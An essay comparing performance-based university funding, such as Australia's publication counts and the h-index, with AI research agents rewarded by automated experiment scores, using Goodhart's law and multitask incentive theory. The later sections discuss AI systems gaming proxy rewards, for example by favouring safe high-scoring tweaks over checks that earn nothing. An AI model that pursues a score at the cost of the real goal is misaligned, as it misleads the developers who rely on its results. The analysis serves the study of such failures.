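# What metric-driven research funding teaches about AI researchers rewarded by results

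## Measured outputs in science policy and experimental scores in AI research

Research is hard to pay for by results, because the value of a finding may take decades to appear and nobody can measure it directly. Governments and universities have therefore often based funding on the papers a university publishes, the citations those papers collect, or the grades that expert panels give them. These are proxy measures, quantities that stand in for the value of the research. Developers of artificial intelligence now use proxy measures too. Some AI systems propose experiments, a program runs them and scores the results, and the scores shape what the systems propose next. Policymakers have forty years of experience with rewards of this kind, while developers have used them with AI systems that work from language models for only a few years.

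### Why funders turned to measured outputs

Governments fund university research in two ways. Research councils and ministries pay for specific projects, usually after experts have read a proposal. Governments also give each university an institutional grant, which it spends on research as it sees fit. Traditionally, universities received that grant as a block, regardless of what earlier grants had produced. Under performance-based funding, part of the grant depends on the government's assessment of the university's past work. Geuna and Piolatto (2015) date the first such system to 1986, when the United Kingdom introduced one with the explicit goal of distributing public money more selectively. Fourteen countries had adopted some version by early 2010.

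The main public argument for funding universities by results was accountability. Jonkers and Zacharewicz (2016), in *Research Performance Based Funding Systems*, a report for the European Commission, describe the government as a "principal" that wants more leverage over its "agents", the universities. Economists use these terms when one party pays another for work it cannot easily observe. A ministry official cannot tell whether a physics department has spent its year well, but paying by results still gives the ministry some influence over the department. New public management, a style of government that relies on monitoring and evaluation, strengthened the argument, and budget cuts later did too. *The Metric Tide*, a British review of research metrics, listed "growing pressures for audit and evaluation of public spending" among the causes of their spread, as Times Higher Education's *Metrics*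 reported. Funders also hoped that competition would improve research by motivating universities and moving money to those that used it best. Jonkers and Zacharewicz call this a widely held assumption and judge the evidence for it mixed.

Ministries count papers instead of asking experts to read them partly because of cost. Biotech Spain's *Improving research systems how to link funding and performance*, a news summary of the Commission report, lists high running costs and slowness among the limits of peer review, in which other experts in the field judge research. Assessment by publication and citation data is cheaper and less intrusive, but according to the same summary, academics are suspicious of it because they expect colleagues to game the numbers.

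Some governments also doubted the experts. Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy, traces a Czech reform to dissatisfaction with peer review. Arnold and Mahieu, in *Performance-based research funding and its role in the research governance policy mix*, place the Czech scheme of the late 2000s among a few in Europe that had no policy aim beyond an "objective" way to share out the money. The doubts had some basis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reviews controlled trials in which referees found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that experimenters had planted in manuscripts. Referees of the same manuscript also agree only weakly. Two officials who follow the same counting rules will at least get the same number, though that number may not mean anything.

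### Formula, assessment exercise and individual threshold

Most of this policy has worked through three instruments. One is the funding formula, which turns measured outputs directly into money for institutions. In the simplest version, the government fixes a total sum, awards points for each output, and divides the money among universities in proportion to their points. Nobody has to read the papers. If two universities compete for 100 million euros and have 600 and 400 points, they receive 60 and 40 million. If the larger one raises its count to 900 and the other's stays the same, the split becomes roughly 69 and 31. If both double their original counts, the split returns to 60 and 40, and the country has twice as many papers for the same money, whether or not it has any more knowledge.

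An assessment exercise is a periodic national grading of universities' research, often by panels of experts who read a selection of it. The grades may go into a funding formula, so assessment exercises and formulas overlap, but when panels do the grading, the funding depends on experts' judgement of the research. Some exercises don't affect funding. The typology of national systems in the Research on Research Institute's *Next-generation research assessment* (2025) separates peer review that affects funding from peer review meant only to help organisations improve. Dutch universities, for example, organise their own evaluations under an informal agreement that the government will not introduce performance-based funding.

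Money may not be the main source of pressure. Hicks (2012), in *Performance-based university research funding systems*, calls the importance of the money "something of an illusion" and attributes the strong incentives to competition for prestige. The sums are usually modest. Arnold and Mahieu report that in Europe only Finland, Denmark and the United Kingdom allocate more than 20% of institutional funding for education and research through performance-based systems, and that Sweden and Norway changed their universities' behaviour with a much smaller share.

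When metrics are used to judge individual scientists, a post or promotion usually requires a minimum number of citations or a minimum score on an index that summarises citations. The best-known index is the h-index, which Hirsch proposed in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output* (2005) as a single number for comparing scientists who compete for jobs and grants. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h.

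If other authors have cited a scientist's five papers 25, 9, 5, 2 and 1 times, the scientist's h is 3, because three papers have at least three citations but there are not four with at least four. If the top paper had 2,500 citations, h would still be 3, but two more citations to the fourth paper would raise h to 4. Hirsch wanted a number that a few "big hits" could not inflate, but he also saw that scientists who set out to raise their index by citing themselves would target papers with citations just below h.

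Hirsch suggested, "with large error bars", that an h of about 10 to 12 might be typical for tenure at a major research university, and about 18 for promotion to full professor. He warned that typical values differ between fields, that scientists outside the mainstream will not reach the highest values, and that a low h does not prove low accomplishment. He also wanted committees to weigh many other factors in tenure decisions. A committee that requires these values of every candidate is treating his estimates of typical careers as minimum standards.

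Rewards for institutions usually also affect the people who work in them. Jonkers and Zacharewicz describe how universities turn the incentives they face into incentives for departments, research groups and individuals, through recruitment, promotion, salaries and bonuses. A formula that a ministry wrote for universities can therefore shape the terms of an individual's contract.

### How far AI systems carry out research in late 2026

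Most AI systems that now do research are agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools such as a programming environment and a literature search. In theoretical subjects they can work for long periods with little direction. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of commercially available coding agents a scope, some papers and an instruction to make progress, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked by September 2026, but they estimated that a full review would take them months, so the quality of the output is much less clear than its quantity.

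Mathematics provides firmer evidence, since a computer can check a proof step by step. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had raised a bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis from about 42% to more than 66%. The bound is the proportion of certain points proven to lie on one line. Reviewers examined the argument, and the proof also exists in machine-checked form.

Gusev and Bernal Neira collect mixed results for experimental work on machine learning itself. Google's ScientistTwo improved on the published method in 86 of 107 problems from conference papers, and human reviewers rated 33 of its manuscripts about as highly as accepted human papers, though most of this evidence comes from the system's builders. In another 2026 study, experts rejected both papers that an agent wrote on open research questions after six days of work. That agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which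 newer models have since surpassed. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, Opus 4.8 completed 10%, while OpenAI reports 65% for its GPT-6 Astra.

The problems given to ScientistTwo came with datasets and programs that score results automatically. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents had no such program, and their output now waits for people to read it. An automatic score removes that wait, which appeals to AI developers much as a publication count appeals to a ministry.

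### AI researchers rewarded by results

An outcome-rewarded AI researcher is an AI system that proposes or runs research, and whose developers use a score that a program computes from the results to train it or to select among its proposals. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) implemented this whole cycle in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. One of their two tasks was to find better ways of training a small language model with 124 million parameters.

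The cycle begins when a language model reads the existing training code and suggests a change in ordinary language, such as mixing information from the previous two or three tokens (words or pieces of words) into the network's representation of the current one. A coding model then turns the suggestion into changes to the program. It makes ten attempts in parallel, revises any that do not fit the existing code up to twice, and passes on the first version that fits. Finally, a scheduler finds free processors and runs the altered training for 25 minutes.

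A program then measures the validation loss, which is the newly trained model's error in predicting text outside its training data, and takes the reciprocal as the score, so a smaller error gives a higher score. The unaltered code had a loss of 3.255, for a score of about 0.307. The best idea in the study had a loss of 3.141, for a score of about 0.318. An idea whose code crashed scored 0, so the gap between a crash and the unaltered code was nearly thirty times the gap between the unaltered code and the best idea.

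The last step is the update, and here Si and colleagues tried two methods that differ in what the score changes.

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model itself, making it more likely to repeat whatever scored higher. Si and colleagues had a model write 128 ideas at a time, ran them all, and applied a standard algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO compares each score with the batch average and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Ideas that scored above the average become more likely in the next batch, and those below it become less likely. If four ideas score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.4, so the strongest push is away from the failed idea, which scored 0.

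Score-guided search changes only the model's instructions, not its weights. A program records every idea and its score. In the study, half of the ideas in the first new round were variants of earlier ones that had beaten the original code. The prompt showed the model those earlier ideas and told it to combine their strengths. For the other half, the prompt contained a random sample of earlier ideas and told the model to produce something completely different. The share of variants grew in later rounds. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system that searches for new algorithms, inspired this design. An agent carries out a very small search of the same type when it edits a program, reruns the experiment and keeps the edit only if the score has risen.

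A search therefore keeps the effects of the score in its record, while reinforcement learning keeps them in the model's weights. If the developers of a search delete its record, the model will propose what it would have proposed at the start. They can also read the record, idea by idea, to find out what the score favoured. After reinforcement learning, the altered weights remain and may affect the model's proposals on problems that nobody has scored. No one can find out what has changed simply by reading the weights.

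Under either method, the outcome depends on how well the score represents what the researchers wanted. Si and colleagues wanted better training methods. They took their task from a public contest that measures how quickly a method reaches a target loss. That measure would have given every experiment a different length, so they instead used the loss after a fixed 25 minutes, which they call a "proxy reward". They also say that they did not test whether the winning ideas would still help at a larger scale or on other data. At least two substitutions, both reasonable, therefore separate the score from the goal.

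A score can guide the choice of research directions only if it keeps tracking research value while people or a training process push hard to raise it. Goodhart's law, a maxim about measures that become targets, gives a reason to expect that it often will not. Science policy has a long record of scores under such pressure. Arnold and Mahieu warn governments that academics will treat any performance-based system as an intellectual challenge and work out how best to exploit it. Geuna and Martin (2003), in *University Research Evaluation and Funding*, compared twelve countries and suggested that the benefits of such systems may at first exceed the costs but that the returns then diminish. Universities had years to adapt to each new rule, whereas the model that Si and colleagues trained went through some 8,700 scored proposals in a single experiment, so a score of this kind could stop tracking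 research value much sooner.

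## Why a rewarded measure stops tracking what it measured

### What Goodhart and Campbell claimed

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England asked one of its economists, Charles Goodhart, to find out whether incomes and interest rates predicted how much money people and firms wanted to hold, and they appeared to. The Bank used his result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, since officials who can predict the demand for money can manage it through interest rates. The new policy began in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship no longer held. In a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart attributes much of the failure to the reform itself. Banks, now free to compete, paid so much for deposits that it arguably became profitable to borrow money just to deposit it again.

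Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries in those years. The breakdown was almost always worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its main indicator. Goodhart turned this observation into a joking footnote for a 1975 conference, writing that a statistical pattern collapses once a government relies on it to control something. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

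The psychologist Donald Campbell made a broader claim a year before Goodhart, in a talk he published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He proposed two "pessimistic laws" about numbers that guide social decisions. The more such a number matters, the more people will try to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Some American police departments, for example, were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. Officers could corrupt the figure by not recording a complaint until they had solved it. They also gave burglars lighter sentences for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including some the burglars had not committed, which distorted criminal justice itself. Campbell took these cases seriously but called his evidence "predominantly anecdotal".

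Both kinds of damage can occur in research. A university that relabels internal reports as publications has corrupted its publication count, which an auditor can correct. If its staff give up long projects because short ones produce more papers, the count may still be accurate even though the research has become worse.

### Four ways to lose the link

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as occurring when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

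The regressional variant is the simplest. Every imperfect measure contains some error, so selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. A committee that funds the applicants with the best pilot results will fund some because their ideas are good and others because their pilots were lucky.

In the extremal variant, selection moves into a range where the measure no longer has the same relationship to what it measured. Among researchers who write between one and five papers a year, those who write more may well contribute more knowledge, but that is weak evidence that someone who writes seventy contributes more still.

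The causal variant occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. Suppose strong research groups attract both foreign partners and citations. Papers with foreign co-authors will then have more citations on average, but a ministry that pays for foreign co-authors will get more of them without getting better research. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same mistake in a reward model, a program trained to score a language model's answers. If informative answers tend to be longer, the program may learn to score length, and selecting the highest-scoring answers then produces longer answers that are no better.

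Adversarial effects come from people or systems with aims of their own, such as authors who agree to cite one another. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases in which the reward created the motive, and give the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

A forum post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that regressional effects don't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the British banks changed their behaviour, whereas regression occurs even if nobody reacts to the measure. But that is a reason for a research funder to study regression first, since it affects even the first round of awards.

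### How much of a high score is error

Suppose each research proposal has a true value V, measured relative to the average proposal, and receives a score M = V + E, where E is error. V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. A funder sees only M and wants to estimate V.

The best straight-line prediction multiplies M by the covariance of V and M, divided by the variance of M. Because the error is independent of the value, the covariance is simply var(V), and the variance of M is var(V) + var(E). With normal distributions, no curved rule predicts better than the straight line, so:

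expected V given M = M × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half and scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring of 100 proposals scores about 3.5. Its expected value is about 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is error, although no score was biased before the funder chose the highest.

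Selection has still helped, since a proposal picked at random would be worth 0 on average. With perfect information, the funder could have had a proposal worth 2.5. A larger pool also helps, since the best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7. Noisier scoring raises the winner's score but lowers its worth. If the variance of the error is 9 instead of 1, the best of 100 scores about 7.9 and is worth only 0.8.

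Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe this predictable disappointment in business decisions. A forum article, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their simplest case, in which three options are all worth zero, the estimates have a standard error of one, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. In Smith and Winkler's Bayesian remedy, the decision-maker starts from an assumption about how true values vary and shrinks each estimate towards the average, more strongly the noisier it is, as the formula above does. If all proposals are equally noisy, this corrects the funder's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged. If the noise differs, it can change which proposal is chosen. With var(V) at 1, a score of 3 with an error variance of 3 implies a value of 0.75, while a score of 2 with an error variance of 1 implies a value of 1.

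*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, therefore says that the regressional variant seems easiest to beat and that the extremal variant is harder to anticipate. But the remedy requires some knowledge of the noise and the true values. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) warns that Bayesian results are sensitive to the assumed spread of true values, arguably even more so after selection.

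Assuming normally distributed errors may also understate the problem, because it makes enormous errors extremely rare. Suppose instead that one proposal in 1,000 triggers a bug that produces a score of 20, whatever the proposal is worth. In a pool of 100, the bug has roughly a 10% chance of appearing, and the winner is still worth about 1.6 on average. In a pool of 10,000, around ten proposals trigger the bug and one of them wins. The winner's average value is then zero, so the funder loses the whole gain by searching a hundred times as many proposals.

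El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove more general results of this type. When errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and value among the top proposals fades, but extremely slowly. When errors are exponentially distributed and values have an upper limit, value stops rising while the score keeps rising, so further selection is useless. They call this a weak Goodhart's law. In their strong version, errors follow a power law, and large errors are more common than equally large values. The correlation among the top proposals can then turn negative, so that further selection does harm.

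They also give a rough guide for errors with thick tails. At a correlation of 0.9 between score and value, which most evaluators would welcome, being more selective than the top 49% may be counterproductive. To select the top 1% safely, a funder would need a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that errors are independent of value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and find that the type of effect stays the same when large values and large errors are both rare. For thick-tailed errors, they construct an example in which too much optimisation does harm.

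Usually nobody knows how common extreme errors are until a search has found some. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, conclude that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and should accept a limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI. The theorems alone don't support so strong a claim, because they also allow for mild outcomes, and which outcome applies depends on the score. Researchers can measure the damage afterwards, but only if they can compute the true reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this by comparing the true reward at full optimisation of a proxy with the highest true reward reached on the way. In science, researchers generally can't compute the true reward.

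### When measured and unmeasured work compete

Regression and bugs can make a score unreliable even if nobody tries to raise it. People who are paid by a score usually do try, and *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic account of what happens then. It opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication, which the tests did not measure. Earlier models of incentives typically had a single task, so a bonus could change only the amount of effort. When there are two tasks, a bonus for one also moves effort away from the other.

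Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for the measured task when an employer cannot measure the other one at all. Leaving out a term for risk, it is:

bonus per unit of measured work = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is what one more unit of measured work is worth to the employer, and B₂ is the same for unmeasured work. The ratio C₁₂ / C₂₂, which comes from the worker's cost of effort, is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 12 and the worker drops half a unit, the best bonus is 10 − 12 × 0.5 = 4. If the worker drops a whole unit, the best bonus is 10 − 12 = −2, so the employer should discourage the measured task. If one task makes the other easier, the ratio is negative and the best bonus exceeds 10.

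Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus at all. Suppose that a researcher enjoys working for up to 40 hours a week and divides them between writing papers, which a ministry counts, and checking results, which nobody can measure. Neither is worth anything without the other, so let the week's value be the hours of writing multiplied by the hours of checking. On a fixed salary, the researcher is equally happy doing either task and spends 20 hours on each because the ministry asks, for a value of 400. Now the ministry adds a small bonus for each hour's worth of papers. Each hour of checking means a lost bonus, so the researcher spends all 40 hours writing, and the value falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that under assumptions like these a fixed wage is best, even for a worker who does not mind risk.

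The result depends on some intrinsic motivation, because someone who disliked every hour of work would do nothing for a fixed salary. Motivation to do the unmeasured task changes the result again. Suppose the researcher cares about being right, and the satisfaction from an hour of checking starts at €20 and falls by €1 with each hour, reaching zero after 20 hours. Without a bonus, the researcher still spends 20 hours writing and 20 checking. A bonus of €5 per hour of writing now displaces only the checking that was worth less than €5 to the researcher, leaving 25 hours of writing and 15 of checking, for a value of 375. At €15 the value is 175, and at €20 the researcher stops checking altogether.

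A small bonus can even help. A perfectionist whose satisfaction from checking starts at €30 and runs out only after 30 hours would write for just 10 hours, producing a value of 300. A bonus of €10 would bring the week back to 20 hours of writing and 20 of checking, but a larger one would shift too much time to writing.

Holmstrom and Milgrom find support for their theory in the electronics industry, where firms tended to employ their own sales staff when individual sales were hard to measure, but this is not evidence about scientists. To address the problem, they suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. A laboratory could pay for routine measurements by the piece and employ the people who interpret them on a salary, but it could not easily separate writing a paper from checking it.

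*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the multitask result to AI systems. Developers give each experiment a limited amount of computing time, which an AI system has to divide as a person divides a working week. If a method uses all of that time to raise the score, it has none left for unrewarded checks.

### Responding to a reward and spreading because of it

A researcher offered a bonus knows about it and changes course. In a text reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart links his law to the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people adjust their behaviour when government policy changes, so patterns from before the change are a poor guide. He adds that the authority also wants to report that it has met its target, so it may tolerate manipulation that it can see.

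Distortion can also spread without anyone responding to the reward. Suppose 10% of laboratories work quickly and publish four papers a year, while the rest work carefully and publish two. Universities fill posts in proportion to papers, and new laboratory heads keep the habits of the laboratory that trained them. The ratio of quick to careful laboratories then doubles each generation, from 1:9 to 2:9 to 4:9, and after four generations 64% of laboratories are quick, though nobody has cheated or changed their methods. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath have modelled this process for unreliable research methods.

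In real institutions, both processes operate together. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) simulates competition in which proxies guide individual decisions and also determine which practices survive. In the simulation, people's own motivation can hold back a pressure that would otherwise make every practice serve the proxy entirely. How strong this restraint is among working scientists remains an empirical question.

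Reinforcement learning is more like the spread of quick laboratories than a researcher's reaction to a bonus. The algorithm that Si and colleagues used would have favoured high-scoring ideas even if the model had no information about the score and no tendency to seek a high one. Maier and colleagues point out that a model trained to maximise a reward almost certainly falls short of that objective, because data and model capacity are limited and training is imperfect, although engineers often assume that the model will act to maximise the reward. Training reinforces whatever happened to score well, including habits that will not score well elsewhere.

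The comparison has limits, because language models can also use information about a score. In a score-guided search, a capable model may infer what scores well from the earlier ideas in its prompt, and write its proposals accordingly.

A safeguard that changes how researchers respond to incentives may do little against selection. Appeals to integrity may persuade the head of a careful laboratory, who will still lose posts to quick competitors. Weak incentives only slow selection. If quick laboratories published 10% more papers instead of twice as many, they would need about 23 generations, rather than just over three, to grow from a tenth of the total to half. That would take centuries in universities, but AI training moves much faster. Developers also can't count on a model having anything like a conscientious researcher's liking for checking. A bonus leaves that liking in place, at least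 at first, whereas reinforcement learning alters the weights on which any similar tendency in a model would depend.

### When a rewarded measure stays useful

Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, considers some forms of the problem unavoidable. A rewarded measure can still be useful if its users don't select more strongly than its accuracy allows. They can check this with little effort by scoring the winner again on fresh data. In the earlier example, the best of 100 proposals would average 1.8 on the second test instead of 3.5, because the second test's error didn't affect which proposal was chosen. The second test has to be independent, because a rerun with the same bug would return the same score of 20.

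It also helps if the easiest way to raise the score is to do the work. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable indicators under "normal teaching aimed at general competence", but not once the tests became the goal of the teaching. In an experiment in Texarkana, contractors whose pay depended on pupils' gains taught the answers to specific questions on the final test. Precautions against cheating may not be enough when the stakes are high. Campbell observed that people trusted Chicago's census more than its elections, even though the elections had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He thought this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, but until recently hardly at all on the census.

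Important work that the measure leaves out needs separate protection. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can safely offer a strong bonus for a measured task if doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier, or if someone else does the unmeasured one on a salary. Otherwise, the employer has to weaken the bonus or find a way to measure both tasks.

Finally, someone has to keep comparing the measure with the goal after the rewards begin, because an earlier correlation may no longer apply. The Bank of England discovered within a couple of years that its relationship between money, incomes and interest rates had failed, because it had regular figures for all three. No ministry has such figures for the value of research, so a publication count could stop tracking that value and still determine budgets for decades.

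## Funding universities by the number of publications

In 1995 the Australian government began to pay universities partly according to how much they published. A paper in *Nature* earned the same credit as a paper in any other peer-reviewed journal. Norway later counted publications too, but gave more credit for those in prestigious journals, and many Chinese universities paid researchers in cash for each paper. The Australian case is the best known, and writers on research policy have often cited it as proof that paying for papers lowers their quality. Since 2017 several researchers have disputed that.

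### What an Australian paper was worth

According to *What happens when funding is linked to publication counts?* (Butler, 2004), the government earmarked about 5% of universities' operating grants for research and research training, and from the start of the 1990s it divided this money by formula. At first the formula counted only the research income that universities won from outside sources. In 1995 the government added publications and postgraduate students. In the 1996 formula for the largest fund, outside income had a weight of 82.5%, publications 12.5% and postgraduates 5%. Publications therefore determined the distribution of only about 0.6% of the operating grants, plus a small part of the postgraduate scholarship money.

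The rules on what counted changed quickly. Universities reported eight types of publication for 1993 and 22 for 1994. After auditors checked a sample of the 1994 lists, the government cut the number to four: books, book chapters, refereed journal articles and refereed conference papers. In later years a book counted as five units and everything else as one. Articles in journals covered by the Institute for Scientific Information (ISI), the company behind the Science Citation Index, were the easiest items to claim, because universities had to prove that any other journal used peer review.

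The value of a unit was the money tied to publications divided by the number of units that all universities reported. Butler worked it out for three years:

| Funding year | Money tied to publications | Units reported | Value of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | A$32.1 million | 42,259 | A$761 |
| 2000 | A$26.6 million | 24,390 | A$1,089 |
| 2002 | A$88.9 million | 26,877 | A$3,307 |

Between 1996 and 2000 the value of each publication rose even though total funding shrank, because the government had stopped counting most types of publication. The value then tripled because the government distributed far more money by formula from 2001. *We're publishing (and perishing) as fast as we can* (O'Neill, 2002), a news report, gives a range of A$761 to A$1,061 for 1995 to 2000, slightly below Butler's later figure.

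A thousand dollars is very little to a university. But Butler (2003) reports in *Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* that many universities passed the money on to the departments, or even the individual academics, whose papers had earned it. Academics soon knew roughly how much money a paper would bring in.

### More papers, mostly in less-cited journals

Butler's most cited article on the subject, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003), reports that Australia's share of the papers in the Science Citation Index rose by 25% in a decade, even though pressures on the universities should have reduced it. Meanwhile, the country's citation impact fell from sixth place among 11 developed countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993, and the gap to ninth place was still widening.

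Impact here means a country's share of the world's citations divided by its share of the world's papers. A country with 2% of the papers and 1.6% of the citations has an impact of 0.8. *Quantity versus quality in publication activity* (Gareev and Peker, 2023) reports that this ratio rose in most of the countries Butler compared as their share of papers grew, but fell in Australia.

To find out where the extra papers had gone, Butler sorted the indexed journals into four groups by how often other authors cited their papers. She re-sorted them for each five-year period, so a journal could move between groups. The universities' share hardly changed until 1989–93, except for some growth in the third group. Between then and 1996–2000, it rose by 28% in the most-cited journals, 15% in the second group, 55% in the third and 100% in the least-cited.

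Growth of this kind can lower average impact even though the best journals are publishing more Australian work. Suppose a country publishes 100 papers in each group, and papers in the four groups receive 10, 5, 3 and 1 citations each. It has 400 papers with 1,900 citations, or 4.75 per paper. If the number of papers in each group grows by Butler's percentages, the country has 598 papers with 2,520 citations. Total citations have risen by about a third, but the average has fallen to 4.2 per paper.

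The formula gave academics little reason to aim for better journals. A good journal might reject a paper, ask for further experiments or take a year to decide, and publishing there earned no more funding than publishing elsewhere. A score for an AI researcher can similarly give it little reason to try more ambitious work. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, a proposal that changed almost nothing but ran without error could earn about 96% of the highest score.

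Butler considered other explanations for the growth in papers. Colleges that had recently become universities accounted for less than a third of it, and staff numbers were rising no faster than before. If the formula was responsible, the same pattern should have appeared in all fields but not in research organisations not covered by it. The pattern appeared in nearly all fields, although growth in the physical sciences was more even, with a 42% rise in the most-cited journals. Hospitals, government agencies and the national research organisation CSIRO showed no turning point around 1989–93.

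Individual universities varied much more. At the University of Adelaide, output in the least-cited journals tripled while output in the most-cited rose by 23%, but James Cook University's output grew fastest in the most-cited journals. Butler attributed these differences to the many other signals that academics receive from grant committees, employers and colleagues in their discipline.

One weakness of her data is that the rule gave academics a reason to move papers into indexed journals from journals outside the index, since indexed journals needed no proof of peer review. This would look like growth in the Science Citation Index even if academics wrote no more papers than before. The moved papers would probably also fall into the less-cited groups, because few academics who had been writing for a local journal could switch straight to a leading one.

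### The challenge of 2017 and the problem of dates

Fourteen years later, van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated the analysis with longer time series in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017) and rejected Butler's main conclusions. In their data, Australia increased both its share of papers and the average impact of each paper, so its total impact grew greatly. They also had difficulty finding the decline when they reconstructed Butler's data. They concluded that if paying for output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

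The *Journal of Informetrics* published several replies. In *When social scientists disagree*, Martin (2017) compared the two sides' claims and asked how they could differ so much. According to Gareev and Peker, he thought the critics had somewhat overstated Butler's claim. They took her to say that Australia's total impact had fallen compared with other countries. But more papers in weak journals can lower the average while the total rises, as in the example above. The critics' evidence that the average also rose is therefore the more serious objection.

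*The effect of the Indonesian higher education evaluation system on conference proceedings* (Purnell, 2019) summarizes Butler's reply to her critics. She pointed out that Australian output in high-impact journals had also grown, but more slowly than in low-impact ones. She also rejected their assumption that a paper in a low-impact journal is necessarily poor research.

Australia had already fallen to tenth place by 1993, the year universities first reported their publications. The government first used the numbers in 1995, and a paper that appeared in 1993 usually came from work done a year or more earlier. The formula could therefore have caused the fall only if universities reacted in advance, though it may have helped to widen the gap after 1993.

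Butler replied that universities knew what was coming and had begun to respond well before the government formally introduced the policy. This is plausible, and her original article had blamed a growing "culture of evaluation" as well as the formula. It compared two universities that had adopted different ways of managing research as early as the late 1980s. But her reply also makes her explanation harder to test, because if universities can respond several years before a rule takes effect, almost any turning point will fit it.

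The longer series of van den Besselaar and colleagues has the opposite problem, because every additional year gives other influences, such as new grant programmes or more foreign co-authors, more time to raise the citation figures. Their claim that the formula did good is therefore no better supported than the claim that it did harm. Gläser (2024), in *Do Governance Instruments Have Effects?*, reviews the dispute and finds that neither side has shown causation. To show it, a study would have to establish that the policy came before the change, that the two are correlated, and that nothing else explains the correlation. Researchers cannot even say exactly when the policy began to affect universities, because universities can anticipate it and it reaches different departments at different speeds.

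The evidence for the shift towards less-cited journals is stronger than the evidence for the fall in rank. The shift occurred in the sector the formula covered, and its timing and direction are roughly what we would expect if the formula caused it. Some of it may reflect a move into indexed journals, but that too would be a response to the rules. The evidence does not show that the formula made Australian research worse, or even that it lowered citation impact over the long run. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model cannot settle either question, because the loss of quality depends on how much academics care about quality for reasons other than funding.

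Part of the disagreement may also come from the choice of quality measure. Gareev and Peker compared the number of papers per researcher with two kinds of quality measure in Russian regions from 2009 to 2021. A larger share of papers in the most-cited quarter of journals was associated with fewer papers per researcher, but higher field-adjusted citation impact was generally associated with more. An analyst who judges quality by journal will therefore tend to find a trade-off between quantity and quality that may not appear in citations. These associations cannot settle what happened in Australia.

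Some odder responses in other countries are harder to explain by anything except the rules. After the Czech Republic introduced its evaluation system, the number of books that met its minimum criteria rose strongly, and universities and departments published their own academics' books. Gläser considers it plausible that the system caused this, because it is hard to think of another reason. In Indonesia, the promotion guidelines of 2012, 2014 and 2017 did not distinguish between journal articles and conference papers, which are usually quicker to publish. Purnell found that conference papers' share of the country's output then rose far above the global norm and above the share in any neighbouring country. More of the conferences also took place in Indonesia. He could not prove the cause either, but after testing several alternatives he judged the promotion system the most likely explanation.

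### Why Australia kept the count

The Australian government had doubts about the publication count long before the academic dispute. In June 1999 a ministerial discussion paper said that the count had probably "stimulated an increased volume of publication at the expense of quality" and proposed dropping the count. The vice-chancellors' committee, which represented all 36 universities in the scheme, objected that no other measure of quality met all the requirements for a national funding formula.

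The universities also had money at stake. In 1999 the government nominally allocated 10% of the main fund by publications, but more than half of the universities, especially the smaller ones, received more than 10% of their allocation this way. One received over 40%, and another five received over 20%. The government dropped its proposal, and two years later it nearly trebled the money it distributed by formula. The Australian Academy of Science, in its *Response—The funding of research and research training in Australian universities*, used the declining citation figures to argue that the block grants gave too little weight to quality. Central Queensland University complained that it spent more on collecting and checking its publication data than it earned from them.

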